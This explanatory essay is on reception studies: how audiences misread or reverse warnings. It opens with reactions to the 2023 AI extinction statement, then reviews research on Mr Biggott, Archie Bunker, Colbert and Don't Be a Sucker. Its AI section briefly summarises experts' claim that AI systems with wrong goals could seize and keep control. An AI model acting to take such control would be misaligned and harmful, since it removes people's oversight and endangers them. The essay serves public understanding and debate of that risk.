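# Why warnings about AI risk get read backwards, and what communicators can learn from reception studies

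## What does it mean to read a warning backwards?

Reception studies examine what audiences take a message to mean, rather than what its maker intended. Since the 1940s, researchers have used interviews, surveys and experiments to record how people find support for their own views in satire and cautionary tales meant to challenge those views. The extreme case is a reversed reading, in which a warning seems to the listener to support, recommend or advertise what it warns against. This now matters in practice to people who warn about artificial intelligence (AI), because their warnings have reached governments and a mass public within a few years, and listeners have drawn very different conclusions from them.

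### A warning in 22 words

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a non-profit organisation in San Francisco, released a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. CAIS's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists among the signatories the Turing Award winners Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the chief executives of three leading AI developers, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

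The organisers deliberately kept the statement short. People find it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*, and the organisers hoped a succinct sentence would remove that obstacle. Columbia Journalism Review gave another reason a week later, which was that the signatories did not necessarily agree on what the threat would look like or how to stop it. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, also did not want a long list of interventions to dilute the message. The statement therefore named a danger and ranked it, but did not explain how the danger arises or tell readers what to do.

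Experts who issue such warnings claim that developers may build AI systems more capable than people, that nobody yet knows how to make such systems reliably pursue the goals their makers intend, and that a system with the wrong goals could take control and keep it. The risk of the worst outcomes, human extinction or permanent loss of human control, is usually called existential risk from AI. Some of the claims have since become more specific. In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a public warning. *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there (making AI systems do what people intend), then put the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade above 10%. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quotes another safety researcher,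 Paul Christiano, on a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term".

Other experts dispute this. *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AI researchers backed Coxon's warning and the Pentagon rejected it. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, calls the end-of-the-world scenarios absurd fantasies, though he thinks AI is already doing harm. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found bold claims that often lacked support. Their sample leaves out the blogs, books and commentaries where much of the debate takes place, so their finding applies more to the academic literature than to the warning itself.

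### What listeners heard

In the *2023 State of the Union Address*, Ursula von der Leyen (2023) treated the sentence as a reason for caution. As president of the European Commission, she quoted it in full to the European Parliament, then called for guardrails and a global scientific panel on AI like the one that advises governments on climate. In the same passage she announced that AI start-ups could train their models on Europe's supercomputers, so she evidently did not take caution to mean building less.

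In PopSci's *Big Tech’s latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same*, Dylan Baker, an engineer at the Distributed AI Research Institute, called the statement "self-serving hype". The media theorist Douglas Rushkoff compared the signatories to people who shout "hold me back!" because they want onlookers to think they are dangerous. On this view, the statement is a sales pitch that advertises the product's power to the public, and perhaps to investors. Rushkoff was more sure of this effect than of the motive, and added that most of the signatories mean well. Lee Vinsel's term "criti-hype" covers a related complaint, about critics who spread a technology's inflated claims.

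Anthropic, whose chief executive signed the 2023 statement, gives the danger of AI as a reason to build it. In *Claude's Constitution*, which describes how the company wants its AI models to behave, Askell and Carlsmith grant that AI might be among the most dangerous technologies in history and call the decision to develop it anyway a "calculated bet". They reason that if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have developers who care about safety at the frontier than to leave it to others. They do not cite the statement, but its 22 words do not rule out their conclusion.

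Others heard the warning as a distraction. Aidan Gomez, who runs the AI company Cohere, dismissed debates about extinction as an "absurd use of our time" (Mollman, *Cohere CEO calls A.I. debates on human extinction ‘absurd’*, 2023). Baker also thought that talk of extinction drew the public and regulators away from exploited labour and stolen data. The organisers wrote in their press release that it was crucial to address the harms already under way, but this was not in the sentence that people signed and newspapers printed.

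### Hall's encoding/decoding model

The usual terms for such differences come from Stuart Hall, a cultural theorist at the University of Birmingham. He first circulated his model in a discussion paper, *Encoding and Decoding in the television discourse* (1973), and restated it in *Encoding/Decoding* (1980).

Researchers had pictured communication as a line from sender to message to receiver. Hall thought this left out the work done at both ends. A television newsroom has to turn an event into a story before it can broadcast it, using professional habits, assumptions about its viewers and codes, the shared conventions by which words and pictures carry meaning. Hall called this step encoding. Viewers then decode the story with their own codes, which may not match the newsroom's. Until they do, the message can have no effect on them. Encoding limits the possible readings, since otherwise an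 audience could read anything into anything, but within those limits producers can only favour one meaning, not guarantee it.

Hall described three positions from which a viewer may decode:

- In the dominant position the viewer takes the favoured meaning "full and straight". This is the preferred reading.
- In the negotiated position the viewer accepts the message in general and makes exceptions close to home. Hall's example is a worker who agrees that everyone must take less pay to fight inflation, and who is still willing to strike for better pay.
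- In the oppositional position the viewer understands the preferred reading and rejects it, putting the message into a different framework. Hall's example is a viewer who listens to a debate about limiting wages and hears "class interest" at every mention of the "national interest".

The responses to the 2023 statement fit this scheme fairly well. Von der Leyen's is close to the preferred reading. Anthropic's position looks negotiated, because the company accepts the danger in general but makes an exception for its own work. The one-sentence statement gives no instructions, though, so one could also call Anthropic's position a preferred reading with an action attached. Hall was writing about television news, where the favoured meaning carried the authority of political and military elites. An open letter from a non-profit organisation is different, even when chief executives sign it. Hall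 also called his positions hypothetical and said they needed testing. Later in the 1970s, David Morley and Charlotte Brunsdon, also at Birmingham, applied the model to the BBC current affairs programme *Nationwide* and its viewers.

### Why opposition is not misunderstanding

Hall wrote that an oppositional viewer may understand a message "perfectly". He thought that when broadcasters complain that they are failing to get their message across, they often mean that viewers have declined to take it as intended.

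*Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (Lazar, Howard and Narayanan, 2023) is a clear example of a warning read backwards. The philosopher Seth Lazar and his two co-authors quote the statement and examine it phrase by phrase. They grant that recent advances may have raised the probability that some future AI system wipes out humanity, but they reject calling this a global priority, which they argue has to be urgent as well as important. If the signatories believe that existing systems or their immediate successors could kill everyone, they argue, the companies among them should shut down their data centres; if the signatories believe the danger is further off, harms already under way should come first. The signatories wrote of risk from AI, but Lazar and his co-authors see risk from the people who control AI, and they note that the industry leaders who signed are well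 placed to gain power from the rules they propose. They reinterpret the statement in almost the same way as Hall's viewer, who hears "national interest" and reads it as "class interest".

One possible answer is Hendrycks's argument in the press release that institutions have to exist before a danger arrives, as the world learned from COVID-19. If he is right, a distant risk can still be urgent. But this is a disagreement about priorities, and explaining the warning more clearly to Lazar would not settle it, because he already knows what it means. The same goes for a critic like Marcus, who thinks the extinction scenarios are invented.

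Ordinary listeners who disagree with the warning also seem mostly to have understood it. *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, a study by the American think tank Rethink Priorities, asked 1,101 US adults for their view of the statement and their reasons, then sorted the comments of the 342 who disagreed. Of these, 36% wrote that other problems mattered more, 23.4% that AI would not cause extinction and 21.6% that AI was not a threat yet. All three reasons respond to the warning as its writers meant it. Another 8.8% wrote that people would stay in control, often because they thought a computer does only what its programmers tell it. They may be wrong about AI, but they still understood the warning.

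The comments show that the word "alongside" is ambiguous. Readers may take it to mean that AI is as grave a threat as nuclear war, that it is in roughly the same class, or only that it belongs on a list of risks. Several respondents objected specifically to the comparison with nuclear war, and a few of them might have agreed with a weaker claim. None of the published themes is a reversed reading, but this is only weak evidence that reversed readings are rare, because Rethink Priorities did not formally analyse the comments of people who agreed or had no opinion.

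### Selective perception and motivated reasoning

Selective perception is noticing and interpreting a message in line with what one already believes. A listener who distrusts technology companies may notice the chief executives among the signatories of the 2023 statement, while one who trusts science may notice the professors, so the two hear different warnings. Hall disliked the term because he thought it made reception sound private and random, when in fact readings cluster by social position. There is a hint of such clustering in the survey, where 43.3% of the younger people who disagreed mentioned other priorities, compared with 27.8% of the older ones. Rethink Priorities found this gap in an exploratory analysis and wants larger studies to confirm it.

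Motivated reasoning usually begins after the listener has understood the message. Wanting a particular conclusion affects which reasons they look for and how much weight they give each one. A person whose salary depends on AI has a motive to find the extinction argument weak, while a person who raises money to prevent extinction has a motive to find it strong, but neither motive shows that the conclusion is false. Surveys can't easily detect these motives, because a respondent who is rationalising can give the same answers as one who disagrees for the reasons stated. Rethink Priorities warns that the reasons people gave may be rationalisations after the fact, in which case respondents would go on objecting even if someone answered every objection.

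### Four things a study can measure

People who say that a warning "failed" or "backfired" may mean any of four outcomes, and a study that measures one may reveal little about the others.

Comprehension means understanding what the message says and what its makers want the audience to conclude. A researcher can test it by asking people to restate the message or to say what the speaker believes. Acceptance means agreeing with the message after understanding it. Attitude change is a shift in people's views, such as how worried they are or how much they favour regulation. Behaviour change is a shift in what they do, such as writing to a legislator or turning down a job at an AI company. Change implies a comparison, ideally with similar people who never received the message.

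The 2023 statement shows that many people can agree with a warning while public worry barely changes. On 2 and 3 June, days after its release, Rethink Priorities polled 2,407 US adults and estimated that 59% of the public agreed with it and 26% disagreed. Yet an estimated 68% worried at most "only a little bit" in daily life about the negative effects of AI, compared with 71% in April, before the statement was released. A randomly chosen American in June had a 52% chance of being more worried than a randomly chosen American in April, where 50% would mean no difference. Even that small change may not have come from the statement, since AI was constantly in the news that spring. The pollsters added that people who agree with the statement may not support any particular policy. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) judged the statement the most successful of the prominent warnings at winning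 attention, but found little strong evidence that such warnings had made the public more interested in regulating AI.

A reversed reading concerns how people understand a message, while a boomerang effect is a change in attitude or behaviour opposite to the one intended, measured against people who did not get the message. A reversed reading can occur without a boomerang effect. Suppose a researcher reads the 2023 sentence to 1,000 people chosen at random and something unrelated to another 1,000. In the first group, 100 people take the sentence as the companies' recommendation of their own product. If those 100 were already enthusiastic about AI and remain exactly as enthusiastic, and nobody else changes either, the two groups will give much the same answers about regulation. The researcher has found 100 reversed readings and no boomerang effect. If the other 900 become a little more cautious,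 the warning has worked on average despite the 100.

A listener may also understand the warning correctly, resent its alarm and become more hostile to regulation, which is a boomerang effect without any misreading. So a study that finds people getting a message backwards, such as the well-known one of conservatives who thought the satirist Stephen Colbert meant what he said, shows how they interpreted it. To show that the message also moved them the wrong way, a researcher has to measure their attitudes or behaviour and compare them with those of people who never saw it.

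## Do audiences take satire as support for what it mocks?

Some people do take satire as support for what it mocks, and researchers have been recording this since 1945. The best-known evidence concerns a cartoon bigot, a sitcom bigot and a comedian who pretended to be a conservative pundit. In each case, people tended to interpret the satire in line with views they already held. It is much less certain how many misunderstood it, because that depends on how the researchers defined understanding.

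### Mr Biggott

The American Jewish Committee (AJC), an advocacy organisation, thought ridicule might help weaken antisemitism and racism in the United States. It commissioned the *New Yorker* cartoonist Carl Rose to draw nine cartoons about a character called Mr Biggott. Mr Biggott was an elderly white man with a spider's web on his head who openly voiced his prejudices, mostly against fellow citizens who were fighting in the Second World War or willing to fight. The AJC hoped that readers in a country at war with fascism would see at once that he was in the wrong, and in 1945 it distributed the cartoons to more than 80 newspapers.

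The AJC's own staff interviewed 26 people about one of the cartoons and found that some had trouble with the message. The AJC also turned to the Bureau of Applied Social Research at Columbia University, which specialised in studying audiences. Most of the Bureau's reports on Mr Biggott are still unpublished, but *The Bureau of Applied Social Research and Comics Studies in the 1940s* (Giner-Monfort, 2024) describes three of them in detail.

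For the first report, Patricia Kendall and Katherine Wolf analysed interviews with 160 white, non-Jewish, working-class men in New York. Each interview took one to three hours and covered three of the cartoons. They found that 31% of the men missed the message completely. Another 33% gave what the researchers called a boomerang interpretation, in which Mr Biggott was part of a plan to stir up racial unrest and increase prejudice. Despite its name, this is a reversed reading, not a boomerang effect. These men didn't necessarily side with Mr Biggott, since a man who takes a cartoon for racist propaganda may approve of it or be disgusted by it. Prejudiced men were especially likely to miss the point, though, and 40% of the sample admitted to prejudice before the interviewer reached the main questions.

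The Bureau then surveyed a random sample of 692 women in Decatur, Illinois, about the same three cartoons. Only 5% understood them fully and 32% understood nothing, but the test was strict. To count as understanding fully, a woman had to do four things: say what kind of man Mr Biggott was, say which public figures shared his opinions, recognise his prejudices and explain what the artist was trying to do. The question about public figures included Americans whom the Bureau regarded as fascists, such as the radio priest Charles Coughlin, which put women who did not follow politics at a disadvantage.

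The women generally disliked Mr Biggott. They often called him cruel, narrow-minded or greedy, and 61.6% likened his views to Hitler's. But some thought the artist was criticising the Nazis and others thought he was supporting them, so a reader could condemn the character and still get the message wrong. Women with more education, and those who already opposed antisemitism, understood the cartoons better. Age, religion, party and income made no difference.

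In a third report, Kendall and Marion Strauss compared the two studies and found that the men had understood the cartoons better than the women. They suspected that the method partly explained the gap, because a man who talks about a cartoon for an hour or more comes to understand it as he talks. The samples also differed in sex, city and religion, so nobody can tell how much of the gap came from the method. The situation of the women in Decatur was probably closer to that of someone glancing at a newspaper.

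### How prejudiced readers escaped the point

Eunice Cooper and Marie Jahoda, who both worked for the AJC, drew on this research in a 1947 article, *The Evasion of Propaganda*. They argued that prejudiced people actively evade a message aimed at them, while many people at the time thought of propaganda as an injection that works the same way on everyone. Johnson (1976), in *The Relationship of Dogmatism Scale Responses to the Detection of the Satire*, lists the four ways they found: people avoided the identification the message invited, denied that the message was valid, moved it into a different frame of reference, or did not understand it.

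A prejudiced reader might see that Mr Biggott is a bigot and decide that the old man is nothing like himself. He might grant that the cartoon condemns prejudice but call it exaggerated. Or he might decide that it makes fun of the rich. That last reading is natural, because Rose drew Mr Biggott in a suit and gloves, with a cane. Kendall and Wolf thought these signs of class might have interfered with the message. Many of the women in Decatur called him a snob.

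According to Giner-Monfort, Cooper and Jahoda also thought that some readers could understand the message at first, recognise the prejudice, distance themselves from it and then give up their original interpretation. If this is right, misunderstanding and rejection are harder to separate than Hall's scheme suggests, because a reader who understood the message and then abandoned that interpretation will look the same in a survey as one who never understood it. The evidence for this sequence is the researchers' interpretation of what people said in interviews. Because the article drew partly on the Bureau's work, it does not independently confirm the Mr Biggott findings.

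### Archie Bunker

In January 1971 the American network CBS began broadcasting *All in the Family*, a sitcom about Archie Bunker, who insults almost every minority and argues constantly with his liberal son-in-law, Mike. The producer, Norman Lear, expected viewers to notice that Archie's logic was hopeless and that Mike made sense. By the end of its first full season, the show was the most watched programme in the country. Critics such as the novelist Laura Hobson objected that Lear had made a bigot lovable.

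The psychologists Neil Vidmar and Milton Rokeach tested Lear's expectation in 1972 and published the results in 1974. According to Johnson, they surveyed 237 high school students in a small midwestern town, all white and two-thirds male, who volunteered during study periods, and 130 Canadian adults drawn from voting records. Vidmar and Rokeach asked everyone eleven questions about the programme and six about their attitudes to other ethnic groups. They then split each sample at the median, so "high prejudice" meant only that a person was in the more prejudiced half of their sample.

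Both halves found the programme about equally funny. In both countries, however, the more prejudiced viewers were more likely to admire Archie over Mike and to think that Archie won in the end. Four other differences were each significant in only one country. Among the American students, the more prejudiced half was more likely to think that Archie made more sense and to watch the programme often. Among the Canadians, the more prejudiced half was more likely to condone Archie's ethnic slurs and less likely to see that the programme was poking fun at him, which is the result that bears most directly on whether people missed the satire. Most viewers in every group, prejudiced or not, thought that Mike made more sense than Archie.

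Popular accounts leave out these qualifications. According to a passage that Longreads reprinted, most bigoted viewers did not perceive the programme as satire. But a viewer can recognise that Lear is mocking Archie and still think Archie is right. This is an oppositional reading in Hall's sense, and asking viewers which character they admire cannot distinguish it from a reversed reading.

Vidmar and Rokeach also argued that prejudiced viewers first mistook the satire for support and then became regular viewers because of it. A single survey cannot establish that order, and other researchers did not find the link between prejudice and regular viewing. John Brigham and Linda Giesbrecht surveyed 118 white and 71 black adults in a Southern city in 1973. Porter reports in *Introduction*, a survey of research on the programme, that they criticised the earlier study mainly for not validating its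 measure of prejudice and for questioning only white people. Brigham and Giesbrecht confirmed part of the original result. The more prejudiced white viewers liked Archie more and were more likely to accept his racial views as valid. But they were also more likely to think the programme harmful to race relations, so they did not see it simply as support for their views. Black viewers showed no such pattern, and the ones who most enjoyed the programme also disagreed most with Archie. Prejudice was not strongly related to how often people watched in either group, and Brigham and Giesbrecht got similar results when they repeated the study in 1975.

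A survey of 233 randomly sampled adults in Portland, Maine, also found no relationship between viewing and authoritarianism, a tendency to favour obedience and strong authority. These viewers saw Archie as a likable loser. They generally disagreed with him and did not think they resembled him, though the more authoritarian viewers judged him slightly more favourably.

Viewers could therefore like Archie without agreeing with him, but some who liked him also agreed with him. In Athens, Georgia, Stuart Surlin interviewed 265 adult viewers and measured their dogmatism, meaning how closed they were to opposing ideas. Dogmatic viewers tended to agree with the characters they liked, while less dogmatic ones could like Archie and disagree with him. A similar survey in Saskatoon, Canada, had much the same result.

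Johnson surveyed 90 students at a private school in Dallas and found no relationship between dogmatism and whether they recognised Archie as the target. But their answers about who was being mocked depended heavily on the wording of the question. When asked which character the programme made most fun of, 47 named Archie's wife Edith, 34 named Archie and 8 named Mike. When asked who was the butt of most of the jokes, 49 named Mike and only 17 named Archie. Yet 84 thought Mike made more sense, while 41 liked Archie and 7 agreed with him. Evidently a viewer can notice that Mike gets most of the insults and still think he makes more sense. The group was small and fairly privileged, but the results suggest that asking whom a programme mocks is a poor test of whether viewers have understood it.

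*Archie Bunker in a Foreign Culture* (1976) followed a national sample of 503 Dutch people through eight broadcasts of the programme and treated choosing to watch, interpreting and remembering as separate questions. It also examined whether the Dutch saw the programme as relevant to their own society or only to America. A prejudiced viewer who thinks Archie is an American problem has understood the satire but avoided applying it to themselves, much as Cooper and Jahoda described.

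### Stephen Colbert

From 2005 to 2014 the comedian Stephen Colbert hosted *The Colbert Report* as a blustering conservative pundit, and he rarely broke character. This is deadpan satire, in which the speaker never signals that he is joking. *The Irony of Satire* (LaMarre, Landreville and Beam, 2009) examined whether conservatives and liberals interpreted his satire the same way.

Researchers showed 332 communication students at a Midwestern university a three-minute clip in which Stephen Colbert interviews Amy Goodman, a left-wing radio host, about the Iraq war. He introduces her as a "super liberal lefty" and says that conservatives are right and liberals are wrong. The students then rated Colbert's sincerity and politics, and placed their own politics on a seven-point scale from very liberal to very conservative.

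The paper calls this an experiment, but every student saw the same clip. In a randomised test, the researchers would have randomly assigned students to different versions, such as a deadpan one and one in which Colbert drops the act, and then compared the groups. The study can therefore show that conservative students interpreted the clip differently from liberal ones, but not that the deadpan style caused the difference.

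LaMarre and colleagues used regression to estimate how each judgement changed with ideology, holding constant the student's sex, race, age, household income, party and how often they watched the show. The coefficients below give the change in each judgement for every step towards the conservative end of the scale. The p-value is the probability of getting a result at least this strong by chance if ideology made no difference.

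| What students judged about Colbert | Coefficient | Standard error | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| He means what he says about liberals | 0.377 | 0.077 | below 0.001 |
| He personally dislikes liberalism | 0.246 | 0.044 | below 0.001 |
| He is socially conservative | 0.119 | 0.043 | below 0.01 |
| He is a Republican | 0.089 | 0.047 | 0.06 |
| He was funny in the clip | 0.017 | 0.044 | above 0.1 |

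The first result, the famous one, is statistically solid, but ideology explained only about 6% of the variation in whether students thought Colbert meant what he said, on top of the 17% explained by the other factors. Women were more inclined than men to think he meant it, and this difference was about as large as that between students four steps apart on the ideology scale. Students who watched the show more often were less inclined to think he meant it.

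The other effects are smaller. Very liberal and very conservative participants, six steps apart on the ideology scale, differ by about 0.7 of a point on the five-point question about whether Colbert is socially conservative. The result on party just misses the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance, and the paper gives the size of the effect as 0.089 in the text but 0.113 in the table. LaMarre and colleagues expected a larger sample to strengthen the result, but it could also have made the effect disappear.

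Reporters presented the study as showing that conservatives could not take a joke. LaMarre told WNYC Studios that the press had widely misinterpreted it. She said conservatives understood that Colbert was being satirical, and even that he was parodying a conservative, but believed his real target was liberal thinking. The programme gave the example of the president of a group whose advertisement against gay marriage Colbert had mocked. She wrote that she had always suspected him of "pretending to pretend to be a conservative". She recognised that he was performing a parody, but thought the parody was itself a pretence.

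LaMarre's account is plausible, and it fits the finding that both sides thought Colbert equally funny. But the questionnaire did not test it directly. Students rated whether Colbert "uses satire and is not serious at all", so a conservative who thought he was using satire but meant what he said could not agree with one half of the statement and reject the other. The funniness ratings don't settle the matter either, because someone may find a clip funny without knowing whom it mocks. The data show that more conservative students were more likely to think Colbert sincere, but are less informative about whether those students had first recognised the parody.

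The paper's evidence on attitudes is also weaker. In an additional analysis, LaMarre and colleagues found that conservative students were more in favour of embedding journalists with the military, a subject of the clip, and more likely to think that Colbert favoured it too. When the researchers controlled for what students thought Colbert believed, the link between ideology and opinion disappeared. They suggested that perceptions of Colbert might be helping to form or strengthen attitudes, and that this could polarise viewers. But the students may equally well have already held their opinions and attributed them to Colbert because they took him for an ally. The researchers could not tell the two explanations apart, because they did not ask for those opinions before the clip or question a group that had not seen it. They called the analysis cursory and asked others to repeat the study with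 adults outside universities.

### Does satire change minds?

*How satirical news impacts affective responses, learning, and persuasion* (Burgers and Brugman, 2022) pooled 70 later experiments, with 22,969 participants, that compared people who saw satire with people who saw something else. People enjoyed satirical news more than regular news but were also more likely to discount it as something not to take seriously. The paper found only limited evidence that satire persuades people on average.

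Persuasion was stronger among students, for television satire, and for satire that attacked people or organisations rather than issues. It was also stronger among Republicans than among other voters. This weakens the inference from the Colbert study that satire pushes conservatives away from its intended message, although an average over many kinds of satire cannot show how they respond to a host whose intent is as hard to judge as Colbert's. A second meta-analysis, *From Punchlines to Punches* (2023), combined 33 studies with 7,469 participants and also found no general persuasive advantage for political satire.

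An average near zero can hide effects that cancel out. In six experiments with 3,139 participants, *The underlying mechanisms of the persuasiveness of different types of satirical news* (2024) traced some of the mixed results to thoughts and emotions that moved attitudes in opposite directions. Brugman, Burgers and Beukeboom (2025), in *More engagement equals more persuasion?*, found something similar with an article adapted from the satirical newspaper *The Onion*, which mocked McDonald's for advertising healthier food and implied that the company only wanted more profit. The researchers randomly assigned 679 people in the United States and 675 in the Netherlands to read this article, a straight news report on the same campaign or a report about Adidas.

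In both countries, readers of the satire distrusted McDonald's more than readers of the straight report did, but no more than people who had read about Adidas. Perhaps the satire had no effect and the straight report, which described the healthier menu without criticism, made the company look better. Enjoyment also worked against the message, because it was associated with less distrust of the company. Still, readers of the satire did not trust McDonald's more than the Adidas group did, so there was no sign of a boomerang effect. However, participants knew in advance that their article came from a website that makes fun of the news, which removed most of the uncertainty that Colbert's viewers faced.

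Satire can also have its intended effect. The Psychologist reported an experiment in which 1,311 people watched either a *Saturday Night Live* sketch mocking the American football player Tom Brady or a video that criticised him directly. People found the two equally critical, but those who saw the sketch rated his reputation slightly lower. PsyPost described another experiment, in which Silvia Knobloch-Westerwick found that satirical clips, like serious news clips, strengthened the political views of people who already agreed with the clips. Satire can reinforce views in this way without viewers misreading it. If some conservatives do hear Colbert as an ally, his show might reinforce their views in the same way, but that would have to be tested.

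Few experiments are designed to test this. In *The Effects of Humor in the Media*, Miczo and Zhao reviewed 47 articles and concluded that most researchers compare something humorous with something that is not, without varying the features of the humour. Such a comparison cannot show whether deadpan delivery is to blame when a joke goes wrong. The studies of Mr Biggott, Archie Bunker and Colbert give good reason to think that prejudice and ideology influence how people interpret satire, but leave open whether satire changes their attitudes. To connect interpretation with attitude change, researchers would have to randomly assign people to a deadpan version, a clearly signalled version or something unrelated, then record what they thought the satirist meant and compare their views before and afterwards.

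## What allows a warning's meaning to be reversed?

The American Jewish Committee came close to such a test in 1947, using an earnest film instead of a satire. Eunice Cooper, who had written about evasion with Marie Jahoda, ran the study with Helen Schneider. It bears on most of the features people blame when an audience reverses a warning's meaning: a speaker who may not mean what he says, a conclusion that viewers must draw for themselves, a villain more appealing than the hero, scenes that make what they condemn exciting, and a danger that seems to belong to another country or time.

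### The *Don't Be a Sucker* study

The US Army Signal Corps made *Don't Be a Sucker* for soldiers during the Second World War, and a shortened version later went to cinemas and schools. A young American called Mike hears a street speaker say that black people and foreigners are taking Americans' jobs. Mike, who is a Freemason, nods along until the speaker attacks the Freemasons. A refugee professor then tells him how the Nazis divided Germans in the same way. Flashbacks follow Hans, a "pure German" by Nazi standards, who believes the party's promises, goes to war and ends up in a nameless grave. Mike tears up the speaker's pamphlet. The film appeals to self-interest more than to kindness, since the sucker of the title is the person who falls for prejudice.

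*Don't Be a Sucker* (Cooper and Schneider, 1948) describes two stages of research. The researchers first interviewed 44 adults, who had pressed buttons during the film to record what they liked and disliked, and 104 pupils at a girls' high school in Manhattan. Another 326 girls at the school filled in a questionnaire about the film. The researchers then turned these reactions into statements they could test in an experiment.

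The researchers randomly divided the second-year students at a mixed high school in Long Island City, New York, into two groups of about 500. Both groups saw a film about vaccination. One also saw *Don't Be a Sucker*, and the other saw a South American travelogue. Four weeks later both groups answered 100 questions on subjects from political parties to school affairs. About 20 of the questions concerned prejudice or Nazi Germany, and none mentioned *Don't Be a Sucker*. The researchers then dropped some students so that the groups matched in age, religion, father's occupation and other characteristics, which left 368 who had seen *Don't Be a Sucker* and 491 who had not. Dropping people after random assignment can create differences between groups, but these groups did not differ significantly on any question unrelated to the film.

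The film succeeded in teaching some students about Germany. Among Protestants, 26% of those who had seen it agreed that Hitler had improved conditions for "pure Germans" before the war, compared with 52% of those who had not. The film-makers had aimed Hans's story at white Protestants, and students of other religions hardly responded to it. Among Catholics, 72% of those who had seen the film agreed that the Nazis persecuted Catholics as much as Jews, compared with 61% of those who had not. The researchers had deliberately made that statement extreme, so the film moved some Catholics in the intended direction but further than the facts supported.

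The film also had a boomerang effect, which goes beyond a reversed reading, because it made some students more complacent about the United States. Among the less prejudiced students, 29% of those who had seen the film agreed that "hardly anyone would listen to a man trying to spread race hate" in America, compared with 19% of those who had not.

This effect is less certain than the result about Hitler. More prejudiced students moved slightly the other way, from 32% to 26%, a difference small enough to be chance. Among all students, about 25% of those who had not seen the film agreed with the statement, compared with about 28% of those who had, which could easily be chance too. The researchers also divided students by religion, prejudice, family origin and course of study, and with so many comparisons a few differences will look significant by luck. The finding is more credible because they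 had predicted complacency from the interviews before they tested for it. But they had not predicted that it would appear only among the less prejudiced, which they called "quite startling". They guessed that students who disliked fascists were glad to believe that a fascist speaker would fail.

### Doubt about the speaker

Listeners who cannot tell whether a speaker is serious may guess based on what they already think, as some of Stephen Colbert's viewers seem to have done. *Truthiness and consequences* contrasts Colbert's television show with his speech at the 2006 White House Correspondents' Dinner. The speech was unambiguous, and the paper suggests that its structure helped listeners work out what he was doing. That is plausible, but the paper analyses his words without varying them in an experiment. The occasion may have mattered as much as the structure, since Colbert was mocking a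 president who was in the room.

Audiences can also doubt a message's sincerity when nobody is joking. Cooper and Schneider noted that people who realise they are watching propaganda may distrust both the content and whoever paid for it. Many of the men who saw the Mr Biggott cartoons went further and suspected a plot. Cooper and Schneider did not measure such distrust, because they focused on reactions they could trace to particular parts of the film.

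### Conclusions left to the audience

*Don't Be a Sucker* was meant to show that fascism could develop in the United States. It relied almost entirely on viewers noticing the parallel between speeches by an American agitator and a German one. The film had no effect on this point, since 29% of students agreed that what happened in Germany could never happen in America, whether or not they had seen it.

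The interviews suggest that viewers reversed the warning because of a difference between two scenes. In the German scene the speaker wins over the crowd, while in the American scene people shrug and wander off. Many viewers noticed this difference more than the similarity and took it as proof that Americans had too much sense to be fooled. "They saw through it all," one said. The film-makers included the American speaker as a warning, but showing him fail gave viewers evidence against it.

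Of the 326 girls who answered the questionnaire, 92 said that something in the film had given them the impression that it could not happen in America. They most often mentioned the crowd's reaction to the agitator, followed by how easily the professor won Mike back. Some may have answered this way because they were asked directly whether anything in the film had given them that impression.

Viewers could also fill a gap with an idea they already had. The film told minorities that they were numerous and would be safe if they stood together. Some people heard only that America had many minorities, connected this with the familiar idea of the country as a melting pot, and concluded that nobody was in danger. Cooper and Schneider tested this by asking students whether they agreed that America had so many minorities that no single one would ever be persecuted. Minority students on the school's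 commercial course were significantly more likely to agree if they had seen the film. Among Protestants on that course, 33% of those who had seen the film agreed, compared with 23% of those who had not, but the difference was not statistically significant. Minority students on the academic course answered much the same whether or not they had seen the film.

Cooper and Schneider called the academic students "more intelligent" and the commercial students "less intelligent", which is a crude measure, but the difference between the two groups recurred. The researchers sorted ten of the film's messages by how openly they were stated, and found that the commercial students had accepted none of the implicit ones. One implicit message was that employers should not discriminate. An agitator in the film demands jobs for "real Americans", and the audience is expected to disagree. Only somewhat prejudiced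 academic students from American-born families clearly did. In that group, 27% of those who had seen the film thought that people born in America should get jobs first in a depression, compared with 49% of those who had not.

Stating a message openly was not enough either. The film says outright that there are no master races, but no group of students became more likely to believe it. The study cannot isolate the effect of explicitness because it covered only ten messages, which also differed in subject and in how strongly people felt about them.

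Earlier experiments in Illinois are consistent with the idea that a subtle film fails to reach some of its viewers. In *Motion Pictures and the Social Attitudes of Children*, Peterson and Thurstone measured young people's attitudes before a film and again soon after it. In 1931 they showed *Journey's End*, a respected anti-war drama, to 301 children in Batavia, whose attitudes to war barely changed. *All Quiet on the Western Front* had a large effect on high school students in another town. Peterson and Thurstone thought *Journey's End* was probably too sophisticated for children of that age, but did not ask the children what they thought it meant.

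### Villains people like

Two concepts from research on persuasion by stories help explain how an audience comes to favour the wrong character. The first is narrative transportation, or absorption in a story, with attention, emotions and mental images all focused on its events. Green and Brock (2000) developed a scale to measure it in *The Role of Transportation in the Persuasiveness of Public Narratives*. In an experiment with 97 people, they found that more absorbed readers held beliefs closer to those in the story and thought better of its protagonists.

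Being absorbed in a story probably makes readers easier to persuade partly because it takes up their attention. A reader who is picturing a scene and worrying about what comes next has little attention left for thinking of objections, and stopping to object would also spoil the story.

The second concept is identification, which Green and Appel (2024) describe in *Narrative Transportation* as temporarily losing awareness of oneself and taking on a character's perspective and goals. It often accompanies absorption, but researchers can measure the two separately. Several studies have found that identification can change attitudes. Audiences may also experience wishful identification, the desire to be like a character, which attractive and intelligent characters are most likely to inspire.

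Viewers can side with a character who isn't good. A film-maker who wants a story to work as a warning needs an absorbed audience, because bored viewers learn little, but absorbed viewers may also stop questioning the villain's views. If the villain has the best lines and clothes, they may see events his way for two hours and treat his punishment as bad luck.

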